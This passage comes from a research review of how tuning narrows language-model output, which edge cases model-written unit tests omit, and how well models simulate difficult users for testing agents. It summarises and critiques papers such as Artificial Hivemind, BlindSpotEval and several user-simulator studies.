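On IFEval, for example, the distance fell by 0.195 among all answers and by 0.178 among correct ones, or 91% as much. The paper reports this share as 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure does not match the paper's own averages, which imply 62% for the Instruct model and 65% for the Think model. The 38% may be the share of the drop due to removed errors, reported by mistake as the share that remains among correct answers. A separate measure, which compares the structure of programs, also points to real narrowing on MBPP. Among correct programs, it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

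The HumanEval figure is less certain than it looks because the base model solved few of the problems. Its average for correct answers therefore comes from a smaller and probably easier set of problems than the Instruct model's.

Removing errors improves a model's output for most purposes, but a tester may want some of those errors. Suppose a base model writes 16 bookings, of which 12 are valid, two have a departure before the arrival, and two have misspelled months. A tuned model then writes 16 valid bookings. The researchers' method would count the loss of the four faulty bookings as removing errors, but those four may have been the best tests of the booking form.

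Not every lost error would have made a good test. A wrong sum in a mathematics answer, for example, is not a boundary value. The models were asked for correct answers, so the results don't show what happens when someone requests a faulty one. Still, a tester can't rely on a tuned model to produce as many faulty inputs by accident as it did before tuning.

A real loss of variety reduces what a tester gains from drawing more samples. The researchers measured a related effect by comparing the accuracy of a model's first answer with that of the most common of its 16 answers. On an algebra task, the Think model without its trace and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both solved about 49% of problems at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and taking the most common answer raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

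All of these results come from one model family at one size. The study's main strength is its comparison with a base model on the same prompts. That comparison is weaker on tasks without checkable answers, because the researchers could not filter out any off-topic answers, which raise the base model's variety score.

### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that asking several models instead of one may add less variety than expected. The researchers chose 100 of about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had made to a chatbot, and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. Within a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two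 models from the same developer gave an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

The researchers also looked at the 50 most similar answers to each request among the answers from 25 models. On average, these 50 came from about eight models, so the closest matches were often from different models. The researchers did not establish why, but the reason may be shared training data or training on other models' output.

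Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the comparison with unrelated answers makes the effect look larger than it is. Answers to the same request share a subject, a format and often a length, all of which raise similarity. They therefore measured pairs of answers that respond to the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how different ideas were identified.

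Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for answers with different ideas. They acknowledge that their unrelated pairs only indicate the scale and are not a matched baseline.

The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two visible clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90% used a river. The second-largest group, thieves, made up less than 5%, and weaving about 3%. The answers are therefore highly concentrated around one idea, with many rare alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues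 tested, so the example makes answers look less varied than they generally are.

Neither study shows whether people would be more varied than models. The river is an old metaphor for time, so human writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Rare answers in a million poems

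*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) also shows a long tail of rare answers, in about 1.1 million poems generated with 16 tuned models. Matthews and Hamilton had 19 models each write a request for every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. This gave them 70,680 different requests, so the results don't depend on the wording of a single prompt.

The models often repeated a few words and phrases in their poems. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and one used "quiet" in 66%. Models in the Ministral family began about one poem in six with "in twilight's hush". But even the model with the smallest range of rhymes rhymed 3,794 different words within two lines of each other, in 9,817 different pairs, though the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of all uses, depending on the model.

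For a collection of 1,442 published human poems, that share was 12%. Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because the human collection is far smaller and has a different mix of forms and subjects. In a small collection most pairs occur only once or twice, which by itself makes the distribution flatter.

Matthews and Hamilton call this pattern laziness because the models can write more varied poems but don't. The large stock of rhymes is good evidence that tuning does not erase rare outputs, but they are still hard to obtain. The five Qwen models used the odd word "unrelentless" in only 20 of roughly 350,000 poems, or about 1 in 18,000.

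The poems also suggest that models do not all converge on the same output. Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, but no other model used it in more than 2%. Two models may therefore be equally repetitive but repeat different things.

### The lighthouse stories

A model's frequent outputs are not necessarily frequent in its training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using five simple prompts, such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88% contained at least one of 11 words, which included "lighthouse", "keeper" and the names Elias, Mara and Elara. A lighthouse appeared in 51%.

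One of the four was an Olmo model, so the researchers could search published training data for the source. They checked three places:

1. In contemporary novels, the name Elias occurred 2.7 times per million words, compared with 2,428 times in the generated stories.
2. In the fiction among Olmo 3's pre-training data, it occurred 4 times per million words.
3. In the stories among its post-training data, it occurred 53 times per million words. This was the highest rate of the three, but still about 46 times lower than in the generated stories.

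Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. Their share rose from 3% of stories in the fine-tuning data to 8% in the preference data and 11% in the reinforcement-learning data.

The search identifies documents from which Olmo could have learned the pattern, but it doesn't show that those documents caused it. Testing that would require retraining the model without them. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning may steer models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, leaving lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

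Whatever the cause, the number of examples in the training data was a poor predictor of how often the models wrote similar ones. If a few thousand malformed bookings were added to a model's training data, the model could write such bookings much more or much less often than they appear in that data.

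## Which edge cases do model-written tests leave out?

Model-written tests most often leave out null, empty and negative inputs, and they rarely check the code that handles errors. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, based on 14,320 generated tests. The prompt strongly affects what the tests cover. For one model, coverage of null inputs doubled when it was prompted to plan its tests first. Nobody yet knows whether mode collapse causes the gaps, because no published study appears to compare a base model with its tuned version on this task.

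### How the study worked

Researchers usually judge generated tests by branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests run, or by mutation score, the share of planted faults that the tests catch. A set of tests can score well on both without including a negative number. Shi and colleagues therefore built BlindSpotEval, a method that lists the inputs, branches and results that a function's tests should cover and checks each one separately.

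They applied it to ObligBench, their collection of 895 complex and 700 simple Java functions from public code. The complex functions are in the top 5% for the number of separate paths through the code, for a score that also penalises nesting, or for both. They typically have about 35 lines, while the simple ones have 3.

Four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Coder 30B) wrote tests for every complex function in four ways:

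- With a direct request, the model received the code and wrote the tests.
- With planning, it first wrote a plan that covered the function's behaviour, inputs, branches and exceptions. (An exception is Java's signal that something has gone wrong.)
- With mutation feedback, it planned and wrote the tests, learned which planted faults they had missed, and revised them once.
- With Panta, a separate tool, software tracked which paths through the function the tests had run and directed the model to the others.

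Multiplying 895 functions by four models and four methods gives the 14,320 tests. Each is a file that can call the function several times.

### Scoring boundary values

BlindSpotEval works out the edge cases for each parameter of a function from the parameter's type and the function's code. A parameter that can hold an object, such as a string or a list, should receive null, Java's marker for a missing value. The tests should also include an empty value for each string or list, zero and a negative value for each number, and both true and false for each boolean. If the code compares a number with a fixed limit, the tests should include values below, at and above that limit.

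The guesthouse's booking form might use this function to confirm a booking:

```java
String confirm(String name, int party) {
    if (party > 8) return "Too many guests";
    return name + ", party of " + party;
}
```

The name has two edge cases, null and empty. The party size has five: zero, negative, below 8, at 8 and above 8. Suppose a model writes two calls, `confirm("Ada", 7)` and `confirm("Ada", 9)`. They run every line and both branches, so branch coverage is 100%. But they cover none of the name's two cases and only two of the five for the party size. Boundary-value adequacy is the average of these shares over the parameters:

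(0/2 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.2

The function has two bugs that these calls miss. It accepts parties of 0 or −1 because the programmer forgot the lower limit, and it turns a missing name into the text "null, party of 7". Adding `confirm(null, 0)` would raise the score to (1/2 + 3/5) / 2 = 0.55 and expose both bugs if the test checks the result. The score counts an input even if the test checks nothing.

### Null, empty and negative inputs

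The tests covered 34.8% of null cases, 38.8% of empty cases and 23.8% of negative-number cases. These three categories are also the most common, making up 17,200 of the 22,752 edge cases that the researchers counted. Coverage was higher for zero, at an average of about 59% over the 16 combinations of model and method, and for booleans, at about 93%.

The comparison with booleans exaggerates the gap, because a boolean has only two values and a few ordinary calls will usually cover both. The averages also seem to be calculated differently. The boolean figures match an unweighted average over the 16 combinations. That method would give 42.9% for empty inputs, so the reported 38.8% is probably weighted toward combinations with more cases.

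Limits that appear in the code were easier for the models to test. With a direct request, GPT-5.4 tested a value exactly at such a limit in 50% of cases and a value above it in every case. Shi and colleagues state that null, empty and negative inputs had the lowest coverage for every model and method, but there are exceptions. For example, with a direct request, Qwen3-Coder covered 51% of empty inputs and only 20% of values exactly at a limit.

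Negative and empty inputs were also among the least covered in the 700 simple functions, which the researchers tested with GPT-5.4 and Gemma. Complexity alone therefore does not explain the omissions. Null coverage was higher than in the complex functions, but only 74 parameters in the simple functions could be null.

### Error handling and default branches

In Java, a catch block handles exceptions. A switch statement chooses among listed values and can have a default branch for any other value. To find out whether tests check this code, Shi and colleagues emptied one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as checked if an assertion (a test's statement of what should be true) then failed.

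The score was 0.100 for catch blocks and 0.312 for default branches, so the tests detected an empty catch block only about one time in ten. Scored in the same way, ordinary if statements got 0.448 and the listed cases of a switch got 0.440. These scores don't measure how often the tests ran the code, because a test can run a catch block without checking what it did.

Some of the gap for catch blocks may come from the method, because emptying a block that only writes a message to a log changes nothing that an ordinary assertion would detect. Catch blocks can also be hard to reach, because the test may have to make a file operation or a network connection fail.

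Tests that did reach an exception checked it less strictly than they checked ordinary results. When the researchers replaced one type of exception with another, the tests detected the change 62.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% for changed return values. Many Java tests accept any exception, so they would pass even if the program threw the wrong type.

Shi and colleagues also argue that PIT, a standard tool for planting faults, makes tests look better than they are. Its score for catch blocks was 0.445. That comparison is hard to interpret because, for every type of construct with a PIT score, the score nearly equals the share of those constructs in which PIT could plant a fault. One of the two sets of figures may be wrong.

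### Default behaviour and ability

The table shows how coverage changed with the prompt, in per cent.

| Model and input | Direct request | Planning | Mutation feedback | Panta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, null | 33 | 66 | 69 | 26 |
| GPT-5.4, empty | 49 | 40 | 55 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4, zero | 56 | 76 | 81 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4, exactly at a limit | 50 | 95 | 100 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, null | 31 | 62 | 66 | 32 |
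| Gemini 3.6 Flash, negative | 24 | 33 | 42 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 31B, null | 22 | 33 | 34 | 36 |

Planning doubled the coverage of null inputs for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Mutation feedback improved null coverage little further but helped with other kinds of input. For example, GPT-5.4's coverage of negative numbers rose from 43% with planning to 62% with mutation feedback.

Shi and colleagues conclude that models appear to struggle to reason about edge cases that are not explicit in the code. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the planning results suggest at least as strongly that the models can test such cases but often don't by default, since both could write many more null tests than they did when simply asked for tests. A real limit on ability is more plausible for Gemma, which had a smaller gain, from 22% to 33%.

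Planning did not help with every kind of edge case. GPT-5.4's coverage of empty inputs fell from 49% to 40%, its score for statements that raise an exception fell from 62% to 49%, and its score for default branches barely changed, from 36% to 34%. By contrast, Panta gave GPT-5.4 the lowest null coverage of the four methods but the highest score for default branches, at 43%. This fits Panta's design, which directs the model to paths through the code, because a null input often follows the same path as an ordinary one. The methods seem to improve mainly the cases they direct the model to test.

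The study cannot show why planning worked, because requiring the plan to cover inputs and exceptions gave the model a hint about edge cases as well as a chance to think ahead. A plan that covered only the function's purpose might have helped less.

Two other papers support the distinction between what models do by default and what they can do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that tuned models failed to produce a required mix of outputs over separate calls, even though they could describe the mix. The same may apply to test plans, which are also descriptions, though the paper is about sampling in general. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) compared the sets of failures that different models and prompts triggered in two systems. The sets overlapped about half as much when the prompt changed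 as when the model changed. Under one tightly structured prompt, every model triggered exactly the same failures.

### How reliable are the percentages?

Some of the missing null tests may not have been worth writing. BlindSpotEval requires a null test for every parameter whose type allows null, even if the function's author never meant it to receive one. Null may then be what Hamburg and Roman call an impossible input. The same applies to negative values for a parameter that can only be a count. The 34.8% is therefore a share of all the null cases that the types permit, and the share among useful null tests could be higher or lower.

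The software also could not classify 29.3% of the arguments in the calls. It recognised values written directly into a call and some simple variables, but not values that other code computes. That probably affects booleans least, since programmers nearly always write them out. An empty list often comes from a constructor or a helper function, so the study may undercount empty inputs. Two of the researchers checked 780 classifications by hand and agreed with the software almost perfectly, but the unclassified arguments remain unknown.

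Excluding failed tests may also bias the results. The researchers scored only 10,329 of the 14,320 tests. Of the rest, 1,437 did not compile, 1,384 failed when run (623 of them because they asserted a wrong result), 1,073 were empty placeholders from Panta, and 97 were excluded for unclear reasons. Extreme inputs may be more common among the failures. For example, passing null to a function may raise an exception, which makes the test fail unless it was written to check for that exception.

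A rough calculation shows how much excluding tests could matter at most, assuming null cases occur evenly across the tests. If all 707 tests that stopped with an uncaught exception had covered their null cases, coverage would rise from 34.8% to 39%. If every excluded test except the placeholders had done so, coverage would reach 49%, and null inputs would still be missing about half the time.

Exclusion could also explain part of the gain from planning. A model that has already listed the exceptions is more likely to write a null test that expects an exception, which passes and is counted. So planning may have increased both the number of null tests written and the number kept. GPT-5.4 had 480 excluded tests. If these were spread evenly across the four methods and every excluded test from direct requests covered null, the 33% would rise to 42%, still well below 66%.

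The models ran at temperature 0, which means the software always chose the most probable token. The study therefore has one answer for each combination of function, model and method. It measures what a model does by default and can't show how often a null test would appear in a hundred attempts.

### Human testers

Shi and colleagues describe these gaps as the happy-path bias already known from human-written tests, but they rely on earlier research for that claim and tested no human-written suites. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bai and colleagues that also found that developers often focus on common paths and neglect edge cases and failures.

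Vathana and colleagues found an average of 5.0 "edge cases" in tests by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.0 in human tests, but they counted every distinct input value as an edge case. By that measure, a test with parties of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 has five edge cases, although none is near a limit. The model's tests were also three times as long.

The model's tests caught 20 of 29 real bugs and the human tests caught 5, but the model was shown the fix for each bug, whereas developers had written their tests before the bug or independently of it. The result is useful for teams that want a test for a bug they have just fixed. It doesn't show whether a model or a person is more likely to test a null input without that help.

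### Asking for boundary values

Asking a model for boundary values does not necessarily produce better tests than simply asking for tests. Guo, Li and Tsuchiya (2025), in *Boundary Value Test Input Generation Using Prompt Engineering with LLMs*, tried both requests with GPT-4o on eight small C and C++ programs, including a date calculator and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They planted about 200 faults by hand, many of them off-by-one errors in limits. They counted a fault as caught if a test made the faulty program take a different path from the correct one. They ran each prompt three times for each program.

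When GPT-4o chose how many inputs to write, the boundary prompt caught more faults than the general prompt on only three of the eight programs. With exactly 50 inputs, Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between the two prompts. On average across all programs and runs, the boundary prompt caught 78% of faults and the general prompt caught 82%. Fifty random inputs caught 48%.

Guo and colleagues examined the inputs and suggest why asking GPT-4o for boundary tests made less difference than one might expect. The model did not fully work out the boundaries when asked for them, and it included some boundary values when asked for general tests, especially when it had to write 50.

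The boundary prompt did worse than the general prompt on the collision-avoidance program, which takes 12 inputs, catching 34% of faults compared with 45%. In one run, the boundary prompt's 50 test inputs reached only 24% of the program's branches, while the general prompt's reached at least 81% in every run. Extreme values in several inputs at once may fail an early check, which would leave the rest of the program untested. These differences are imprecise because each prompt had only three runs, and newer models may respond differently.

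### Finding the input that breaks a program

Competition programming allows a larger test because contestants submit thousands of wrong solutions that good inputs should expose. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 problems from the competition site Codeforces, with 200 wrong solutions to each. The paper tests 19 models on two tasks. In the coverage task, the model is given only the problem and writes up to 20 inputs, and its score is the share of wrong solutions that at least one input exposes. In the exposure task, the model is given one wrong solution and has a single attempt to write an input that exposes it.

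| | Coverage, 1 input | Coverage, 20 inputs | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-32B (best model) | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% |

With 20 inputs, the best model came very close to the experts, but it was far behind when it had to find an input that would break a particular program. Seeing the faulty code seems to have helped the experts enormously and the models very little. But the two tasks used different selections of wrong solutions, so their scores are not directly comparable. The expert figures come from only two people and 20 problems, and all 19 models date from 2025 or earlier.

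Qwen3-32B exposed 52% of the solutions that gave wrong answers but only 21% of those that were too slow. Exposing a slow program usually takes a very large input, which is awkward to write out one token at a time. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) found that many methods tried to build inputs that were too large, so the test ran out of memory or time. For problems that allow only inputs with a very particular structure, some methods produced no usable tests.

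### Does mode collapse cause the gaps?

Mode collapse could plausibly make edge cases rarer, since Karouzos and colleagues found that some of the variety that tuning removes consists of faulty outputs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) uses a version of a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning to write input generators, to reduce the risk that reinforcement learning had already narrowed the model's output. The paper reports no comparison with a later version, so this choice is not evidence that the risk was real.

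Shi and colleagues generated their tests at temperature 0, so their results are not good evidence of mode collapse either. Typicality bias makes likely answers likelier but does not change how equally useful answers rank. Suppose a base model includes a null call in 30% of its tests for `confirm`, and tuning reduces this to 5%. At temperature 0, both models would most likely leave it out. Such a collapse would matter a lot to someone who draws a hundred tests but hardly at all to someone who takes only the most likely one. The omission they found must therefore have another cause, unless tuning also changed which answer was most likely.

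Models may leave out some edge cases because the human-written tests in their training data leave them out too. The training data may also contain relatively few tests of any kind. *FuzzAug* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that test files make up less than 20% of code files in popular Python and Java projects.

More varied test inputs can still leave out edge cases. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) made generated email addresses and colour codes more varied, which raised branch coverage of two Python libraries by 13% and 5%. But most of the strings were valid, so they left some of the code that handles invalid strings untested.

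Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found a similar limit with random inputs to competition problems. The share of wrong solutions that the tests caught levelled off below 100% as they added more tests. Their explanation is that the tests tend to succeed and fail together. If each test has a probability *p* of exposing a fault and the average correlation between tests is ρ, then *n* tests are worth only about

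n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, 50 tests are worth about 8.5 and catch the fault 85% of the time. A hundred tests catch it 87% of the time, and no number gets past 89%. The ceiling is an approximation, since a generator that gives every input some probability would eventually find any fault, though perhaps only after an impractical number of tests.

Mode collapse could raise ρ by making the tests more alike, but Ma and colleagues measured the levelling-off with random inputs, so correlated tests alone are not a sign of mode collapse.

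Tuning can also make a model better at finding unusual inputs if it is rewarded for doing so. In *HarnessLLM*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe typical model-written inputs as "simple and homogeneous". They trained a small model with reinforcement learning and gave it the full reward only when its test passed on a correct program and failed on a buggy one. On one benchmark, the share of responses with at least one bug-exposing input rose from 52.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 82.5% after reinforcement learning. Part of the gain may come from quantity, because the final model could write up to 20 tests per response and the earlier one wrote one. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always push a model towards ordinary inputs.

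The closest studies don't show whether base and tuned models differ in the edge cases their tests leave out. He and colleagues compared existing code models with versions they fine-tuned on tests, but they measured whether the tests compiled, had correct assertions and covered branches. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* did compare base models with tuned ones and traced the sampling failure to instruction tuning, but it did not measure edge cases in tests.

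Researchers could test the cause directly by giving a base model and its tuned versions the same functions, with a few sample tests to show the base model the format. They could draw a hundred tests per function from each model and count how often null, empty and negative inputs appeared. The training data would be the more likely cause if these inputs were already rare in the base model's tests, while tuning would be responsible if they were common there and became rare afterward. The Olmo 3 versions that Karouzos and colleagues compared would suit this experiment.

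## Can a model write flawed, contradictory or uncooperative input when asked?

Language models can write flawed and uncooperative input when asked, but they often tone it down, exaggerate it or correct the flaw without saying so. General requests such as "be impatient" are unreliable. Precise instructions based on real behaviour work better, as does training on real conversations. Separate software can also add some flaws to an ordinary message after the model has written it.

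The most detailed evidence comes from user simulators, which are language models that play the user to test another system in conversation. For the guesthouse, a simulated guest might try to change a booking by chatting with an AI agent that can look up and edit the records. The test is useful only if the simulated guest is sometimes as unclear, curt or stubborn as real guests.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

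In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The tasks come from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline bookings and retail orders while following company policy. Each task gives the customer a goal and some facts. The researchers always used GPT-5.2 as the agent and changed only who played the customer.

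People sent three words or fewer in 29.0% of their turns, and GPT-4o did so in 1.0%. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of turns, compared with 15.3% for people. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed only those, while GPT-4o put them in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The simulated conversation took three turns and the human one took eight.

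When the agent opened the wrong reservation, the person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do.

To score each simulator, the researchers compared it with people on features such as these. If a feature has the value *m* for the simulator and *h* for people, the score is

200 × min(m, h) / (m + h),

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o scores about 7 for short turns and 48 for politeness. An overall index combines these scores with the agent's success rate and the simulator's ratings of the agent. The best simulator reached 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another.

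The feature scores compare averages, so they can miss the rare behaviour that a tester looking for edge cases would want. For example, a simulator whose customers are all slightly annoyed could match the human average just as closely as one with mostly calm customers and a few furious ones.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, also found that models were too polite. They used records of 200 people on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and asked models to predict what each person would do or write next. In conversations with customer service, real users often expressed strong negative emotions, while the models' messages were mostly neutral or positive. The researchers had removed hate speech and other harmful material from the records, so real users were probably ruder than the comparison suggests.

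The models also blurred the differences between people. Among real users, behaviour varied about 0.29 times as much within one person as between people. For simulated users the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, so two simulated people differed little more than one simulated person did from one occasion to the next.

### Why an easy user inflates an agent's score

An easy user gives an agent fewer chances to fail. If a guest supplies the name, dates and booking number in the first message, the agent never has to notice that something is missing, ask for it and remember the answer. An agent with a 5% risk of ruining the task on each turn would complete 86% of three-turn conversations but only 66% of eight-turn ones, although its ability is the same in both.

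In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose simulators produced a higher success rate than people did. *Lost in Simulation*, a study by Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that agents' success varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

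Some of the gap between people and simulators may come from how τ-bench scores tasks. It counts a task as solved only if the final database exactly matches an expected state. Of the conversations that failed this check, participants considered 70.6% successful. Some participants may have strayed from their instructions, for example by accepting a different item, which would make the agent fail the check without having done anything wrong.

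An agent's low success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models fine-tuned to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. If a simulated guest mistakenly gives the wrong booking number, the agent can't complete the task, and its failure reveals little about the agent.

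Newer models do not seem to play more difficult users. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of τ-bench conversations when frontier models such as Claude Opus 5 played the customer. They compare this with 63.6% when real people played the customer, but Zhou and colleagues obtained that figure with the older GPT-5.2 as the agent. People might have had more success with GPT-5.5, so the true gap could be smaller than 20 points.

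### Asking for a difficult user

The simplest remedy is to describe a difficult user in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The table shows how often some features occurred, in per cent.

| Feature | People | Default prompt | Difficult-user prompt |
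|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a polite word | 11 | 44 | 28 |
| Words that come in the first two turns | 32 | 43 | 38 |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Turns with emotional words | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give information, as intended. But it also made the simulator express too much uncertainty, and emotional words became rarer, falling from 1.3% to 0.7%, although the prompt called for frustration. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment is small, and the change in emotional words could be chance. But people rarely used emotional words in these tasks, so a prompt that calls for frustration may make a simulator less like them even if the simulator follows it.

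Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *RealUserSim* that models exaggerate handwritten instructions about behaviour to unnatural extremes, and that the result varies greatly between models. They call this "directive amplification". An instruction to be impatient might therefore have almost no effect on one model and make another implausibly impatient.

An exaggerated simulated user can still reveal a chatbot's faults. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) prompted GPT-4o to play challenging users who push a chatbot to its limits while remaining human-like. These users triggered breakdowns more effectively than cooperative ones did. GPT-4o also labelled the breakdowns, so the result depends partly on the accuracy of those labels.

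### Scripting the behaviour

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, leave less of the difficult behaviour to the simulating model. They start with a cooperative simulator and add separate modules for four kinds of behaviour:

- For unavailable services, a model reads the user's goal and adds three requests that the agent has no means of fulfilling, such as a window seat when the booking system cannot reserve seats.
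- For off-topic talk, a model writes remarks or questions that suit a randomly chosen persona, and software merges them into the user's messages. If the agent ignores them, the user complains.
- Impatience starts when the agent reports a failure, or when the user has supplied everything and is still waiting. Each such event raises the probability of an outburst, which may be an insult, a threat or a demand to hurry. After the first outburst, the user stays cynical.
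- For incomplete messages, the system either rewrites a message in the very brief style of real chat users or cuts it off at a random point.

The random cut is useful because the model doesn't have to write badly. The model writes "I want to reserve a train for 2 people", and a program cuts this to "I want to res". A second module tracks which facts have reached the agent, so the user later repeats whatever the cut removed.

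The researchers tested five agents on τ-bench and MultiWOZ, a set of travel-booking tasks. The table gives the MultiWOZ success rates of three of the agents, in per cent.

| User's behaviour | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7 | 62.6 | 48.3 |
| Asks for unavailable services | 89.3 | 54.8 | 47.2 |
| Talks off topic | 89.3 | 49.4 | 27.2 |
| Impatient | 90.7 | 47.5 | 41.0 |
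| Sends incomplete messages | 88.2 | 48.6 | 26.1 |

Off-topic talk reduced success the most, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative users across all agents and both benchmarks. Agents apologised much more when users were impatient. These apologies used up some of the 30 steps allowed per conversation and could make the user angrier.

Shim and colleagues also compared their modules with a simulator that received only a description of the behaviours in its prompt. They combined two behaviours at a time, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. On MultiWOZ, the modules lowered the agent's success rate more than the prompt did in five of the six combinations. When simulated users talked off topic and sent incomplete messages, the agent succeeded in 87.6% of conversations with the prompt alone and 76.1% with the modules. Nine human judges rated the modules' conversations more realistic about 70%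 of the time.

The method deliberately requires every simulated user to eventually give the agent all the information it needs, and the researchers regenerated any conversation in which this did not happen. This makes success rates comparable, but it excludes a guest who never gives an arrival date or who gives up halfway through.

### Searching for human-like personas

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, search automatically for instructions that make a simulator behave like real users. They call the results Persona Policies. The search improves a Python program that writes the instructions, and it repeats these steps:

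1. The program asks a language model for several personas that suit a task. Each persona switches certain behaviours on or off, starting from a list of terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity.
2. A further request expands each persona into detailed instructions for the simulator. The customer's goal stays the same.
3. The simulator follows each set of instructions in a full conversation with an agent.
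4. Software measures 19 features of the user's messages, such as their length and how often they push back, and compares them with real conversations.
5. A language model reads the scores, along with excerpts from the best and worst conversations, and edits the program.

The score in step 4 has two parts. The first comes from a classifier trained to tell real users from the default simulator, which estimates how human each conversation looks. The second, coverage, measures whether the personas together span the range of real users. The search keeps the best program for each combination of the two, so it doesn't converge on a single style.

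The evolved instructions describe actions more than character. Examples include leaving the order number out of the first message, answering only one question at a time, and writing in lower case with abbreviations. This may explain why they worked better than a general request for a difficult user. On retail tasks, the classifier gave the default simulator an average 11% probability of being human. Personas from a single prompt raised this to 29%, and the evolved personas raised it to 78%.

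Sixteen people then read 87 retail conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the customer to be human 80.4% of the time for evolved personas, 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the default simulator. The sample is small, but these judgements are better evidence than the classifier's scores, because the search had optimised for those scores.

Chopra and colleagues also trained one agent on conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture that included the evolved personas, then tested both in 239 live chats with 36 people. The agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, and the other completed 29.5%. The paper describes this difference of 6.9 percentage points as a 23% improvement, which is a relative figure. If each agent had about half of the chats, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so it could easily be due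 to chance. An analysis that adjusted for the task found a larger effect, with the odds of success about twice as high for the agent trained on the mixture.

### Training a simulator on real conversations

Phan and colleagues changed the simulating model itself. Their simulators, called MIMESIS, start from Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters and go through three stages of training:

1. The model learns to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's, from about 21 million examples.
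2. It learns to write a private thought before each message. The examples come from 2,155 conversations in which real users recorded why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply.
3. It goes through reinforcement learning on 24 kinds of simulation task. One of these rewards it for realistic but difficult behaviour in customer-support conversations.

For that last task, the researchers identified 13 behaviours in the recorded conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others include refusing to answer a question, adding requirements after the agent has made progress, stating a false premise and contradicting an earlier message. The last two resemble the contradictory inputs that a tester of the booking form would want. For example, a guest might ask for a room for two and later mention three adults without acknowledging the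 change.

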